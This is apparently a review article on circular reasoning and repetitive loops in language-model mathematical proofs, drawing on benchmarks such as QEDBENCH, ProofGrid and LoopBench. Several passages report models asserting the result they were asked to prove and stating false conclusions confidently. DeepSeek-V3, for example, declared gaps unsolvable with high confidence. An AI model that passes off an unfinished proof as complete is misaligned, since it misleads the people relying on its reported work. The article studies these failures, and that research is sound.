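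The judge is right if we develop geometry in Euclid's order. Euclid extends AB beyond B to a point D with BD = BC. Triangle BCD is then isosceles, so its angles at C and D are equal. Angle ACD contains angle BCD, so it is larger than the angle at D. In triangle ACD the larger angle faces the longer side, so AD > AC. Since AD = AB + BC, it follows that AB + BC > AC. This proof doesn't use shortest paths. They come later, after the length of a curve has been defined, usually as the least upper bound of the lengths of chains of straight segments joining successive points of the curve. By this definition no curve from A to C can be shorter than the segment AC, because that segment is one of the chains. But Gemini needed the route through B to be strictly longer, and in this development the proof that every curve leaving the segment is longer uses the triangle inequality, so Gemini's premise depends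 on its conclusion.

Archimedes did it differently. In *On the Sphere and Cylinder* he assumed that the straight line is the shortest of all lines with the same ends. Chinese middle-school textbooks also treat this as a basic fact and derive the triangle inequality from it, much as Gemini did. Given that starting point, the proof is short but sound, provided that the principle makes the segment shorter than every other path. (If other paths could be equally short, it would follow only that AB + BC is at least AC.)

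The triangle inequality is the principle applied to paths with a single corner, so the premise already contains the conclusion. The same is true of every inference from a general claim to an instance, such as from "all whales are mammals" to "Moby Dick is a mammal". Such an inference is worthless when the reader has no reason to accept the general claim without first accepting the instance. Whether that is the case here depends on the axioms, and the problem did not specify any.

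Some other problems in the dataset specify what a solver may use. One about a square allows only the properties of squares and right triangles and the rules for congruent and similar triangles. When a problem sets no such limit, the judge can be too strict. DeepSeek-R1 proved the test for divisibility by 11 from the fact that 10 and −1 leave the same remainder on division by 11, and so do their corresponding powers. The judge called the proof incomplete because the problem listed rules only for adding and subtracting remainders. Guo and colleagues overruled it because the problem did not rule out other standard facts. By the same standard, it would be fairer to ask for a justification of the triangle proof's premise than to call the proof circular. The dataset's average rate of circularity, 5% of incorrect proofs, depends on many such decisions by the judge.

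### Verbose circularity in university mathematics

Human experts found clearer cases in harder material. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, collected 272 proof problems at late-undergraduate and early-graduate level, from ten fields including analysis, number theory and combinatorics. They reworded each problem so that models could not simply recognise it. Five models wrote proofs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. The 48 evaluators, all with at least PhD-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours marking the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Two evaluators marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. (The researchers also had seven models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, mark the proofs, to test how well models judge.)

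The evaluators gave 67.7% of the proofs a score of at least 0.9, which counted as a pass. Combinatorics was much harder for some of the models. Gemini passed 72.7% of those problems, Claude 27.3% and DeepSeek 9.1%. These percentages would fit a set of 11 problems.

The researchers use the term "verbose circularity" for what happened on one combinatorics problem, an identity about Eulerian numbers. These numbers count the orderings of 1 to n in which a given number of entries are larger than the entry before. o3-deep-research scored 0. The evaluator found its proof very long and full of errors, with several paragraphs that seemed to go in circles, and wrote that it "eventually just assumes what is to be proved". Claude scored 0.25. It started from a wrong formula for the numbers' generating function (a power series with the numbers as coefficients). Some of its later calculations were substantial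 and correct, but it ultimately "just asserted a slightly different form of the statement to be proved".

The comment on o3 lists two faults, revisiting and assuming the goal, but only the second makes the argument circular. A third proof labelled as verbose circularity was not circular. In it, DeepSeek misread the notation and tried to prove a different, false statement. The evidence for verbose circularity is therefore two proofs of one problem, and the researchers don't count how often it occurred elsewhere.

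They also describe "circular logic" in a number-theory problem about how the primes are distributed. The proof was not allowed to assume the prime number theorem, which states that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/log x. GPT-5 Pro and Claude both assumed it, and both received the comment that this "makes the question pointless". o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem but used the fact that the nth prime is approximately n log n, which is the same theorem in another form. There are n primes up to the nth prime p, so n is approximately p/log p. For large n, the ratio of log p to log n is close to 1, so p ≈ n log n.

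Still, the prime number theorem has its own proofs, so an argument that uses it can establish its conclusion. The models' mistake was using a theorem that the exercise meant them to avoid. The evaluator thought the problem "strongly suggests" this restriction, which leaves some room for doubt. The same comment accompanied scores of 0.25 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.5 for Claude. The case resembles the triangle proof more than the Eulerian one.

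A smaller case shows that whether a proof seems circular can depend on how the reader fills a gap. In an algebra problem, o3-deep-research had to show that a map φ between two fields of numbers, which preserves addition and multiplication, leaves every fraction q unchanged. It wrote φ(q) = qφ(1) = q. The evaluator took the first equality to come from the multiplication rule, φ(q·1) = φ(q)φ(1). Getting from φ(q)φ(1) to qφ(1) then requires replacing φ(q) with q, which is the result to be proved, so the evaluator wrote that the step "essentially assumes itself to prove itself".

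But the equality follows from addition alone. If q = m/n, adding n copies of φ(q) gives φ(m), which is mφ(1), so φ(q) = (m/n)φ(1). The step is sound if the proof includes that line, but otherwise the reader has to guess which argument was intended. Three other models gave no adequate reason why φ leaves fractions unchanged, and each scored 0.75. o3 scored 0.5, partly because of another complaint about its wording.

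### Why length hides the premise

A proof about the sum of odd numbers can also go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a model writes: "From S = 2T − n we get T = (n² + n)/2. Hence S = 2T − n = n²." The first sentence replaces S with n², an unstated step that assumes the result to be proved. But the formula for T is correct and familiar, and it has an easy independent proof (writing the sum forwards and backwards and adding the two), so a reader who knows it will probably accept it without asking where it came from.

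A careful reader can catch this when the two sentences are side by side. If thirty lines of algebra separate them, the reader has to remember how the model obtained T, and every line in between may be correct. A reader who closely checks ten randomly chosen lines will see the one bad line 83% of the time in a 12-line proof but only 17% of the time in a 60-line proof. A longer proof also gives the model more chances to rewrite the goal until it no longer looks like the goal. Comparing each premise with the conclusion word for word won't help then, so the reader has to work out whether one implies the other.

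Language models used as judges can also overlook missing steps in a proof. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, includes a solution in which Alibaba's QwQ-32B concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was "operational" and had "dispensers". The puzzle contained a rule connecting these, but the model did not cite it. A formal verifier rejected the step, but all the language models used as evaluators accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. A judge that does this would also supply the missing proof of the formula for T, and so accept a circular argument.

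Gonzalez and colleagues think that model judges treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", whereas human experts follow the chain from hypothesis to conclusion. This would explain why a long proof with many correct lines can get high marks even if it assumes its conclusion. Typesetting also seems to have a small effect. Two of their seven judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in those two judges' marks.

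### Graphs of dependence

A chain of support is easier to follow if the proof records it. Zhang and colleagues' DAG-Math framework represents mathematical working as a graph. They had models write each step as a reason, the numbers of the earlier steps it relies on, and a conclusion, in that order. In the logarithm problem, for example, step 4 cites step 1 (the equation) and concludes that x > 1.

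Each step in this format may cite only earlier steps, so the steps cannot form a cycle. But the goal can still appear as an unsupported starting point.

The framework's main measure, logical closeness, looks in the other direction. A solution is logically closed if every conclusion except the final answer supports at least one later step. If the answer is also right, Zhang and colleagues call the solution perfect reasoning. They tested five models on three 2025 competitions, with 32 solutions per problem. The models differed widely in how often they got the right answer, but much less in how often their reasoning was perfect. Two of them also ran with extended thinking on the 2025 AIME:

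| Model | Right answers | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking | 49.2% | 24.5% |

Thinking raised both figures. The gap between them shrank for Flash, from 35 to 28 points, but grew slightly for Flash-Lite.

These gaps don't measure how often the logic is bad, because a sound argument can include conclusions that no citations link to the answer. In one correct solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the area of a seven-sided figure, 8 of the 33 conclusions were like this. Two recorded the order of points on a side, which later steps used without citing. Four were side remarks. The last two were areas of triangles, needed for a method that the model dropped before finding the answer with coordinates.

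A circular proof, on the other hand, can get a perfect score. For example, a proof might go "every number has a prime above it", "so there is no largest prime", "so there are infinitely many primes". Each step supports the next, and the last one is right. The framework wasn't designed to catch this, because it assumes that individual steps are correct and leaves checking them to other tools. It could be adapted by adding a program that lists every step that cites no earlier one and compares it with the facts given in the problem and an agreed list of theorems. The program would flag "every number has a prime above it" because it is in neither.

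*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) proposes a circularity score, where lower is better, for systems that explain a verdict on a factual claim with a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. For simplicity, the metrics apply only to trees of arguments at most two levels deep, which are far smaller than a long proof. Any such method also requires someone to recognise first when two differently worded statements mean the same thing, because a premise that rephrases the goal forms no visible cycle until the two are merged into a single node.

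A formal verifier avoids part of the problem because it accepts only the listed premises and what follows from them. If the goal appears early as an unsupported line, the verifier rejects it. Someone still has to decide which premises to list, so formalising the triangle problem would mean choosing between Euclid's premises and Archimedes'.

### Circular dependence and contradiction

Statements can depend on one another in a circle without contradicting one another. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether language models can tell circular dependence from contradiction. In one example, statement A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "B is true and A is false". Checking A requires checking B, which requires checking C, which requires checking A and B again, so following the references never gives an answer. But trying all eight combinations of true and false shows that exactly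 one is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

Bae generated 144 families of such systems, each with four, five or six statements. The model had to classify one statement as true, false, underdetermined (if it could be either) or inconsistent (if no assignment worked). The main analysis used 56 families whose circular version had exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Bae calls this wrong answer a phantom paradox.

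Each circular system had several controls:

- A grounded twin replaces the references that close the cycle with their actual values. In the example, A and B would each simply assert something true, and C would stay as it is. The solution is the same, but a reader can now find it step by step.
- A constraint twin expresses the same conditions as logical formulas about named variables, without any mention of truth.
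- A perplexity-matched control is a grounded system whose text is about as predictable to the model as the circular one. It tests whether models react merely to unusual wording.

The test covered four open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, their rate of answering "inconsistent" was 31.0 percentage points higher for circular systems than for grounded twins, 36.4 points higher than for constraint twins, and 37.1 points higher than for perplexity-matched controls. The gap with grounded twins was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama, but only 11.6 for Qwen and for the smaller Llama, where it could have been due to chance.

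Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. The models correctly answered 32% of the circular systems, 72% of the grounded twins and 18% of the constraint twins. The constraint twins were the hardest, but the most common wrong answer on them was "underdetermined". The perplexity control adds less evidence than it appears to, because in 159 of the 171 matched cases the control was the grounded twin. It does show that the grounded twin's wording was already about as predictable as the circular system's.

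When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same, though the average gap hardly changed. The models had some ability to recognise real contradictions, answering "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular systems that had no solution and 43% of those that had at least one.

This is nearly the opposite of accepting a circular proof, because the model treats a circle as ruling out a solution instead of as providing support. Both mistakes confuse whether statements can be true together with whether anything establishes them. But the models in the experiment were fairly small, and Bae warns that models trained to reason on similar puzzles may behave differently, so the experiment tells us little about why o3-deep-research assumed an identity about Eulerian numbers.

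### Logic, assumptions or failure to stop

A poor grasp of logic would explain only some of the circular proofs. Gemini's inference about the triangle was valid, and, judging by the evaluator's comments, so was the use of the prime number theorem. The problem in both cases was the choice of premise. Guo and colleagues similarly attribute models' failures on basic geometry theorems to weak knowledge of the subject.

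If models don't know what they are allowed to assume, telling them should help. Guo and colleagues tried a prompt that required models to respect any limits in the problem and to prove non-trivial theorems from basic knowledge instead of citing them, though it didn't specify which theorems count as basic. The prompt did not consistently help. Out of 200 problems, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro proved seven more than without the prompt, o4-mini one fewer and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 nine fewer. These totals cover every kind of error and come from single attempts, so the prompt could still have reduced circularity.

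Neither explanation fits the Eulerian proofs very well. Claude did substantial correct work, then asserted a version of the identity it had been asked to prove. No choice of axioms would allow that, and the rule against it is not subtle. It looks more like Claude couldn't find the remaining steps but still had to finish the proof.

Another proof from the same benchmark supports this reading. The task was to show that Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes in a network, can need exponentially many update steps when some distances are negative. o3-deep-research built a network and calculated that the number of steps grew only like n², which contradicted the claim. It still asserted that the algorithm must need exponentially many steps, on the grounds that there are exponentially many routes to examine. The evaluator pointed out that it had confused the number of routes with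 the number of steps.

Models don't always do this. GPT-5 Pro recognised that one of Gonzalez and colleagues' problems, about spanning trees (minimal sets of links that connect a network), included a false statement, though it then proved a wrong replacement. But an explicit way to stop may help when a statement is true and the model can't prove it. *RMA* (2026) describes a system of agents for research mathematics that cannot mark a proof as solved while a critical step rests on an unproved lemma, or on a cited result that hides the main difficulty. It can instead end the attempt as "stalled". An agent that had got as far as S = S could then report that rather than write S = n².

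## Long derivations that repeat themselves

A model that can't finish a proof may keep writing and return to statements it has already reached, instead of asserting the goal or reporting that it is stuck. Often this only wastes steps, and sometimes it helps, but the model can also get into a loop and never reach a conclusion.

### Cycles in equational proofs

The clearest counts of revisiting come from ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark. Its 15 tasks ask models to write proofs, check them or restore missing parts, and a program marks the results. Three of the tasks use equational proofs, which are chains of expressions where each step uses a given equation to replace part of the expression.

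The equations f(X) = g(X, b) and g(a, Y) = h(Y), where X and Y can stand for anything, give a two-step proof that f(a) = h(b). The first equation turns f(a) into g(a, b), and the second turns that into h(b).

In the gap-filling task, the model gets 200 proofs of this kind, each missing a run of steps, and must supply a chain that joins the two ends. The gaps average about 12 steps, and the model has about 25 equations to choose from. It may use an equation in either direction but cite only two per step. Seven of the gaps have no solution, and the correct response to those is an empty list.

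Since the equations work in both directions, a model can undo any step it has just taken. For example, it could write f(a) = g(a, b) = f(a) = g(a, b) = h(b). This proof is valid, but it takes four steps instead of two.

The table shows how many of the submitted proofs contained a cycle. The last column gives the share of all 200 gaps that the model handled correctly.

| Model | Proofs written | Proofs with a cycle | Share with a cycle | Gaps handled correctly |
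|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 154 | 64 | 42% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 199 | 42 | 21% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 | 138 | 16 | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 3 | 194 | 19 | 10% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 3 | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 140 | 4 | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 146 | 4 | 3% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 104 | 1 | 1% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 114 | 1 | 1% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 183 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 | 0 | 0% | 61% |
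| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 183 | 0 | 0% | 82% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote no proofs with cycles. (Arkoudas and Batzoglou name one version of Claude Opus in their text and another in their results table.)

Magistral and Llama wrote the most cycles and got very few gaps right, but the cycles can't be what made their proofs wrong. Magistral got only about 8 of the 200 gaps right, so at least 50 of its 64 proofs with cycles must have had another fault. The cycles and the errors probably both occur because a model that can't tell which equation leads towards the target makes some invalid moves and others that take it back to where it was. The Claude model's longest attempt, which was also incorrect, repeated many steps and ran to 322, although no gap was longer than 31.

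A low count of cycles doesn't by itself show skill. GPT-4o wrote none, but its proofs were mostly too short to fill the gaps, and a short proof has few chances to repeat anything. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that the share of repeated steps in each proof would be a better measure. A proof can also be longer than necessary without returning to any expression, as in Gemini 3 Pro's longest correct proof, which filled a 23-step gap with 35 steps.

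Some models rarely attempted a proof. DeepSeek-V3 returned an empty list for 156 gaps, when only seven had no solution, and its typical confidence in these wrong verdicts was 4 out of 5. Such models often explained their answers by citing "time constraints and complexity", which are reasons to give up but not to believe that no proof exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did better, returning an empty list with low confidence and explaining that there might be a solution it could not find.

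### When going back is useful

These counts cover only the proofs that models submitted. A reasoning model may have gone back many times in its chain of thought before writing a proof without cycles.

Going back after an approach fails makes sense if the solver then tries something different. Suppose only one of five approaches works and the solver doesn't know which. Picking at random each time takes five attempts on average, while remembering the failures and avoiding them takes three. A solver who starts over with the same wrong approach every time will never finish.

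Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, looked for places where a chain of thought returns to an earlier kind of step. They treated each line as a step and averaged the network's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) over that line. They then clustered all the steps into 200 groups with similar averages. Each group is a node in a graph, and a chain of thought is a path from node to node. A cycle is a return to an earlier node, not counting immediate repeats.

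The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary language model, and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on chains of thought written by R1, a larger model. This kind of training is called distillation. The distilled model's paths contained cycles much more often, and it returned to its most revisited node about five times per problem on average. Cycles were also more common on competition problems than on school word problems.

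In this comparison, the distilled model revisits nodes more often and is also more accurate. But each node represents a kind of step rather than a particular statement. One node, for instance, contains both "10 × 30 = 300" and a multiplication from a different problem. A model that multiplies, adds and then multiplies again therefore completes a cycle even if every line is new. Length also matters, as in ProofGrid. There are only 200 nodes, so a path that moves between nodes 200 times must return to at least one of them, and the cycle count isn't adjusted for the length of the working.

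More cycles do not always go with better results, either. Among distilled models of four sizes, cycles were most common in the 14-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter model was the most accurate. Cycles also increase on harder problems, where models make more mistakes. Minegishi and colleagues compared two versions of a training set for reasoning and found that training on the better version increased the distance between the two nodes furthest apart among those the model reached. This fits the example of the five approaches, in which returning to the start helps only if the solver then tries something new.

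### How often models get into loops

Whether a model gets into a loop depends partly on how the program picks each token. The program first divides the network's scores for the possible tokens by a number called the temperature, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between them. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, the first rises to about 98% at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

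Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark with 100 problems for each of seven kinds of task that tend to provoke loops. Three are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, finding paths through a grid, and logical paradoxes. GPT-5 wrote the problems. The instructions tell the model to be "meticulous" and not to skip any steps.

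The researchers count output as a numerical loop when a block of digits repeats without interruption for more than 500 tokens in total, and as a statement loop when the same sentence or group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times.

At temperature 0.6, the highest looping rate was 62%, for a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With thinking on and default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. On the 2025 AIME, all the models looped on 0% to 10% of the 30 problems, or at most three.

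The table shows how the rates on LoopBench changed with temperature for four open models. The last is instruction-tuned, which means it was trained to follow requests, but it has no special training in long reasoning.

| Model | Kind of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Numerical | 30.6% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| | Statement | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
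| Distilled Qwen 32B | Numerical | 21.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| | Statement | 45.4% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Numerical | 33.4% | 26.4% | 18.0% |
| | Statement | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Numerical | 50.2% | 24.8% | 18.9% |
| | Statement | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models and almost disappear at high temperature. Numerical loops occur in every type of model and are harder to get rid of. In Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, they became more common as the temperature rose.

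Some of LoopBench's problems make these rates hard to interpret. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. If each digit is a token, that answer counts as a numerical loop under the definition.

Two other samples have no solution. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, except the two endpoints. The sum starts at 0, ends at 36 and changes by 1 with each move, so every path must pass through a point where the sum is 3.

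In the other, sixteen perfectly rational logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, each with a hidden number. Each can see the other numbers in their own row, and the host announces that every row adds up to 50. They could all work out their own numbers by subtraction in the first round, but under the problem's premises nobody knows theirs for 35 rounds. A model that accepts either problem as stated can search forever.

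Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on ordinary competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, the distilled Qwen 7B looped in 49% of its responses. Duan and colleagues found a rate of 17% for the same model on the 2025 AIME at temperature 0.1, but they also used a setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, which Pipis and colleagues did not use. How often a model loops therefore depends heavily on the settings used to run it.

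The measured rate also depends on the definition. When Pipis and colleagues tried a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

Pipis and colleagues find that larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family. In the distilled Qwen models at temperature 0, the rate falls from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between a model's size and how often it loops, but their own figures show that statement loops at temperature 0.6 become less frequent with size in both the distilled Qwen family and Qwen3. Comparing models from different families hides this pattern because the families differ so much in their training.

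### How a loop develops

Duan and colleagues propose a sequence of events for statement loops, based mainly on the distilled Qwen 14B and Qwen3-8B.

The model first reaches an impasse, where it has not found a solution but continues to write. It then produces a dense run of sentences that start with words such as "But" and "Wait". The network's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, tends to be high at these words. The researchers compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones and found that these words were most frequent just before a loop began. These words also received an unusually large share of the network's attention, which is the weight that each earlier token has in computing the next one.

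The model then starts to repeat ideas before it repeats exact sentences. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by their hidden states, much as Minegishi and colleagues had done, and found that the reasoning kept returning to the same few groups well before any sentence recurred exactly. One group contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which are worded differently but make equally little progress.

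Once exact repetition starts, the model gives nearly all the probability to the next token of the repeated text, so entropy drops almost to zero. The hidden states for a given word become almost identical from one repetition to the next. Attention goes mostly to the first tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. In a loop, the recent tokens are all repetitions, and they receive more and more attention as the loop continues.

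A model can enter a numerical loop without writing "But" or "Wait". A long run of zeros or a recurring decimal fills the recent text with repeated digits, and the model then continues the pattern.

This account rests mostly on observation. Attention and entropy change at about the same time as the repetition begins, but this doesn't show that either causes it. To find out, researchers would have to alter the attention to the repeated tokens and see whether the loop stopped. Duan and colleagues instead changed the text, inserting the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer" into ongoing loops. Given up to 4,000 more tokens, models then finished their chain of thought in 58% to 80% of numerical loops. Loops are therefore easier to break from outside than the low entropy might suggest, though the experiment did not measure whether the answers were right.

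Models can also start looping without reaching an impasse. Pipis and colleagues found that most models looped more on hard AIME problems than on easy ones, as the impasse account would predict. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% of the time on easy ones. But Phi-4-reasoning looped more on the easy problems. It often found the answer and then endlessly repeated lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

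### Predicting a loop before it starts

If meaning repeats before words do, a program could watch for the change and interrupt the model early. Duan and colleagues built a detector of this kind for statement loops. They first trained a linear classifier to tell looping sentences from normal ones. For sentence i, it takes the average hidden state hᵢ in the last layer and computes a score

xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b,

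where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means that the sentence looks like part of a loop.

A single high score may be a fluke, so the detector adds up the evidence by a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).

Here r is the average score in normal responses. The sum grows while scores stay above that average and shrinks when they fall below it, but never goes under zero. The detector raises an alarm once the sum has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

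Suppose that r is −2 and the detector raises an alarm when the sum is above a threshold of 5 for three sentences in a row. Scores of −2.5, −1 and −3 give sums of 0, 1 and 0, so the one higher score has no lasting effect. If the next scores are −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the sums are 1.5, 3.5, 6, 8.5 and 11.5. The last three are above 5, so the detector raises an alarm.

In tests on eight models, the detector warned of 64% to 76% of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before they began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught somewhat more loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

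So many false alarms are surprising, because the researchers set aside 50 normal responses per model for calibration and put each threshold at least 20% above the highest sum among them. If new normal responses resembled those 50, only about one in 51 should exceed even the highest sum. Either the normal responses in the test must have differed from those used for calibration, or the detector's settings did not carry over well. An alarm in a looping response counts as a success however early it comes, so some successes may be false alarms that happened to precede a loop.

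Where loops are rare, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false. For the distilled Qwen 7B, it caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms in 24% of normal responses. At temperature 0.6, this model got into statement loops on about 7% of AIME problems. If the detector performed equally well there, 1,000 responses would produce about 50 correct alarms and 224 false ones, so more than four in five alarms would interrupt normal reasoning.

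Acting on the warnings helped slightly on LoopBench. The distilled Qwen 7B finished its chain of thought in 88% of responses when asked to conclude at the first warning, compared with 80% when asked after repetition had begun.

### Whether the repeated text is a premise

A simpler explanation for loops is that when text has already appeared several times, the model has good evidence that it will appear again. Duan and colleagues instead describe the text in a loop as a logical premise for its own return. If it really were one, loops would be closely related to circular arguments.

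Numerical loops support the simpler explanation. A run of zeros contains no claim that could serve as a premise, and models without training in reasoning produce such runs as often as reasoning models do. Phi-4's repeated announcements about its answer don't serve as premises either.

An experiment that gave two models the same text supports the same conclusion. OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small model distilled from the outputs of QwQ-32B. In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. At temperature 0, the small model got stuck repeating that "the word is the two letters in order". Pipis and colleagues cut its text off just before the final loop and had both models continue from there, five times each. The small model looped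 every time, while QwQ never did and usually got most of the way to a solution. What follows logically from a text doesn't depend on which model continues it, so a logical premise in the text can't explain the difference.

QwQ was also much more likely to take a useful step. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ's 50 continuations at temperature 0.7 contained at least one of the key ideas, such as that no two letters after G can be paired, compared with only one of the small model's.

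The premise account fits another of the small model's loops better. The task was to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, E, but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. That implied E = 0, which is impossible. The model noticed the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake at least five more times.

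In this case the wrong sum was a premise, and the contradiction followed from it. The contradiction was a reason to reject that premise, but the model used the sum again because the same mistake was still the most likely continuation each time it reached that point.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced both kinds of loop in a small network trained from scratch to find paths through graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a junction where five paths of four nodes each branch off. The network receives a list of all the connections between the randomly numbered nodes and has to reach the end of one particular path. Node numbers are not statements, so nothing in this task can act as a premise.

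In the first experiment, the network learned from walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each node and otherwise returned to the start. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard because it requires tracing the path to its end. A network that can't tell the five paths apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally among them, which gives each path 0.14 and leaves 0.3 for returning to the start. At temperature 0, it therefore returns to the start every time it reaches the junction.

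More generally, if a model learns to go back with probability p and can't tell which of n other steps is right, going back becomes its most likely choice when p > (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, this happens when there are three or more other steps. The training walks often went back too, but they always reached the goal eventually, so a model can get stuck in a loop even if none of its examples did.

The trained network behaved much like this. At temperature 0 it reached the goal in only 5% of cases, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. The loops disappeared when the paths were short enough for the network to learn the right choice. In a version whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, raising the temperature to 1 got the network out of most loops but didn't teach it which path to take at the junction, and it still took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for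 a perfect learner.

The second experiment removed the difficulty. The training walks chose among the five paths at random, followed one to its end, and returned to the start if it was wrong. A network that learned this exactly would choose each path equally often, but the trained network had slight preferences that tended to persist. Its first choice at the junction was the same as on the previous visit 80% of the time. At temperature 0 it kept taking the same wrong path and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At higher temperatures it succeeded about 99% of the time.

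The network's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though it never acted on that choice at temperature 0. Its preferences therefore did not come only from its own earlier moves in the text. Imperfect learning can start a loop, which self-reinforcing prediction can then keep going.

Pipis and colleagues returned to the first experiment to see how repetition reinforces itself. They added looping walks, which only alternated between the start and the junction, to the training data at a rate of one in 1,000. This hardly affected the network's predictions early in a walk. But as a loop went on, the network's predicted probability of returning to the start rose towards 1, whereas it stayed roughly constant without the extra walks.

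A perfect predictor would do the same. In an ordinary walk, a round trip from the start to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk makes one every time. The chance that a given walk is a looping one starts at 0.1% and rises to about 10% after three round trips in a row, 71% after five, and 92% after six. The predictor grows more confident that the walk will keep repeating because past repetition is good evidence that more will follow.

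Language models also see some repetitive text in training, and chains of thought add a lot of restating and backtracking. This may be why the reasoning versions of Qwen and Phi-4 often looped on AIME problems while the instruction-tuned versions rarely did. But a graph with five paths is far simpler than a chain of thought, and Pipis and colleagues don't claim to have found every cause of loops in real models.

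In the second experiment, one change to the training walks did stop the loops at temperature 0. After the first visit to the junction, the new walks were 0.1 less likely to take each path they had already tried. The network trained on them still went back to the start after every wrong path, but it never took the same path twice and always reached the goal.

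## Whether models detect these errors in proofs

The small model that looped on the digit problem detected the contradiction each time it reached one, but never found the step that caused it. How well models can find such steps affects how their errors should be interpreted. A model that accepts a bad inference wherever it appears may never have learned the rule that the inference breaks, whereas one that rejects the inference when shown it alone, but writes it in its own proof, has some grasp of the rule and fails to apply it while writing.

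### Steps that models write but reject in isolation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou looked for this in one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, which has 300 problems in propositional logic, where letters stand for whole statements and are joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each step of a proof has a conclusion and the statements it should follow from, so a program can check every step separately.

In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". This is invalid, because A16 might be true and A15 false. When the researchers later asked GPT-5.2 about this inference alone, it said the inference was invalid and gave the same counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It may have confused this premise with the one before it, "if not A4, then not A10", which together with A10 does imply A4. But a mix-up of names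 is less likely to explain another step, where Gemini inferred A10 from A8 and "A8 or A10".

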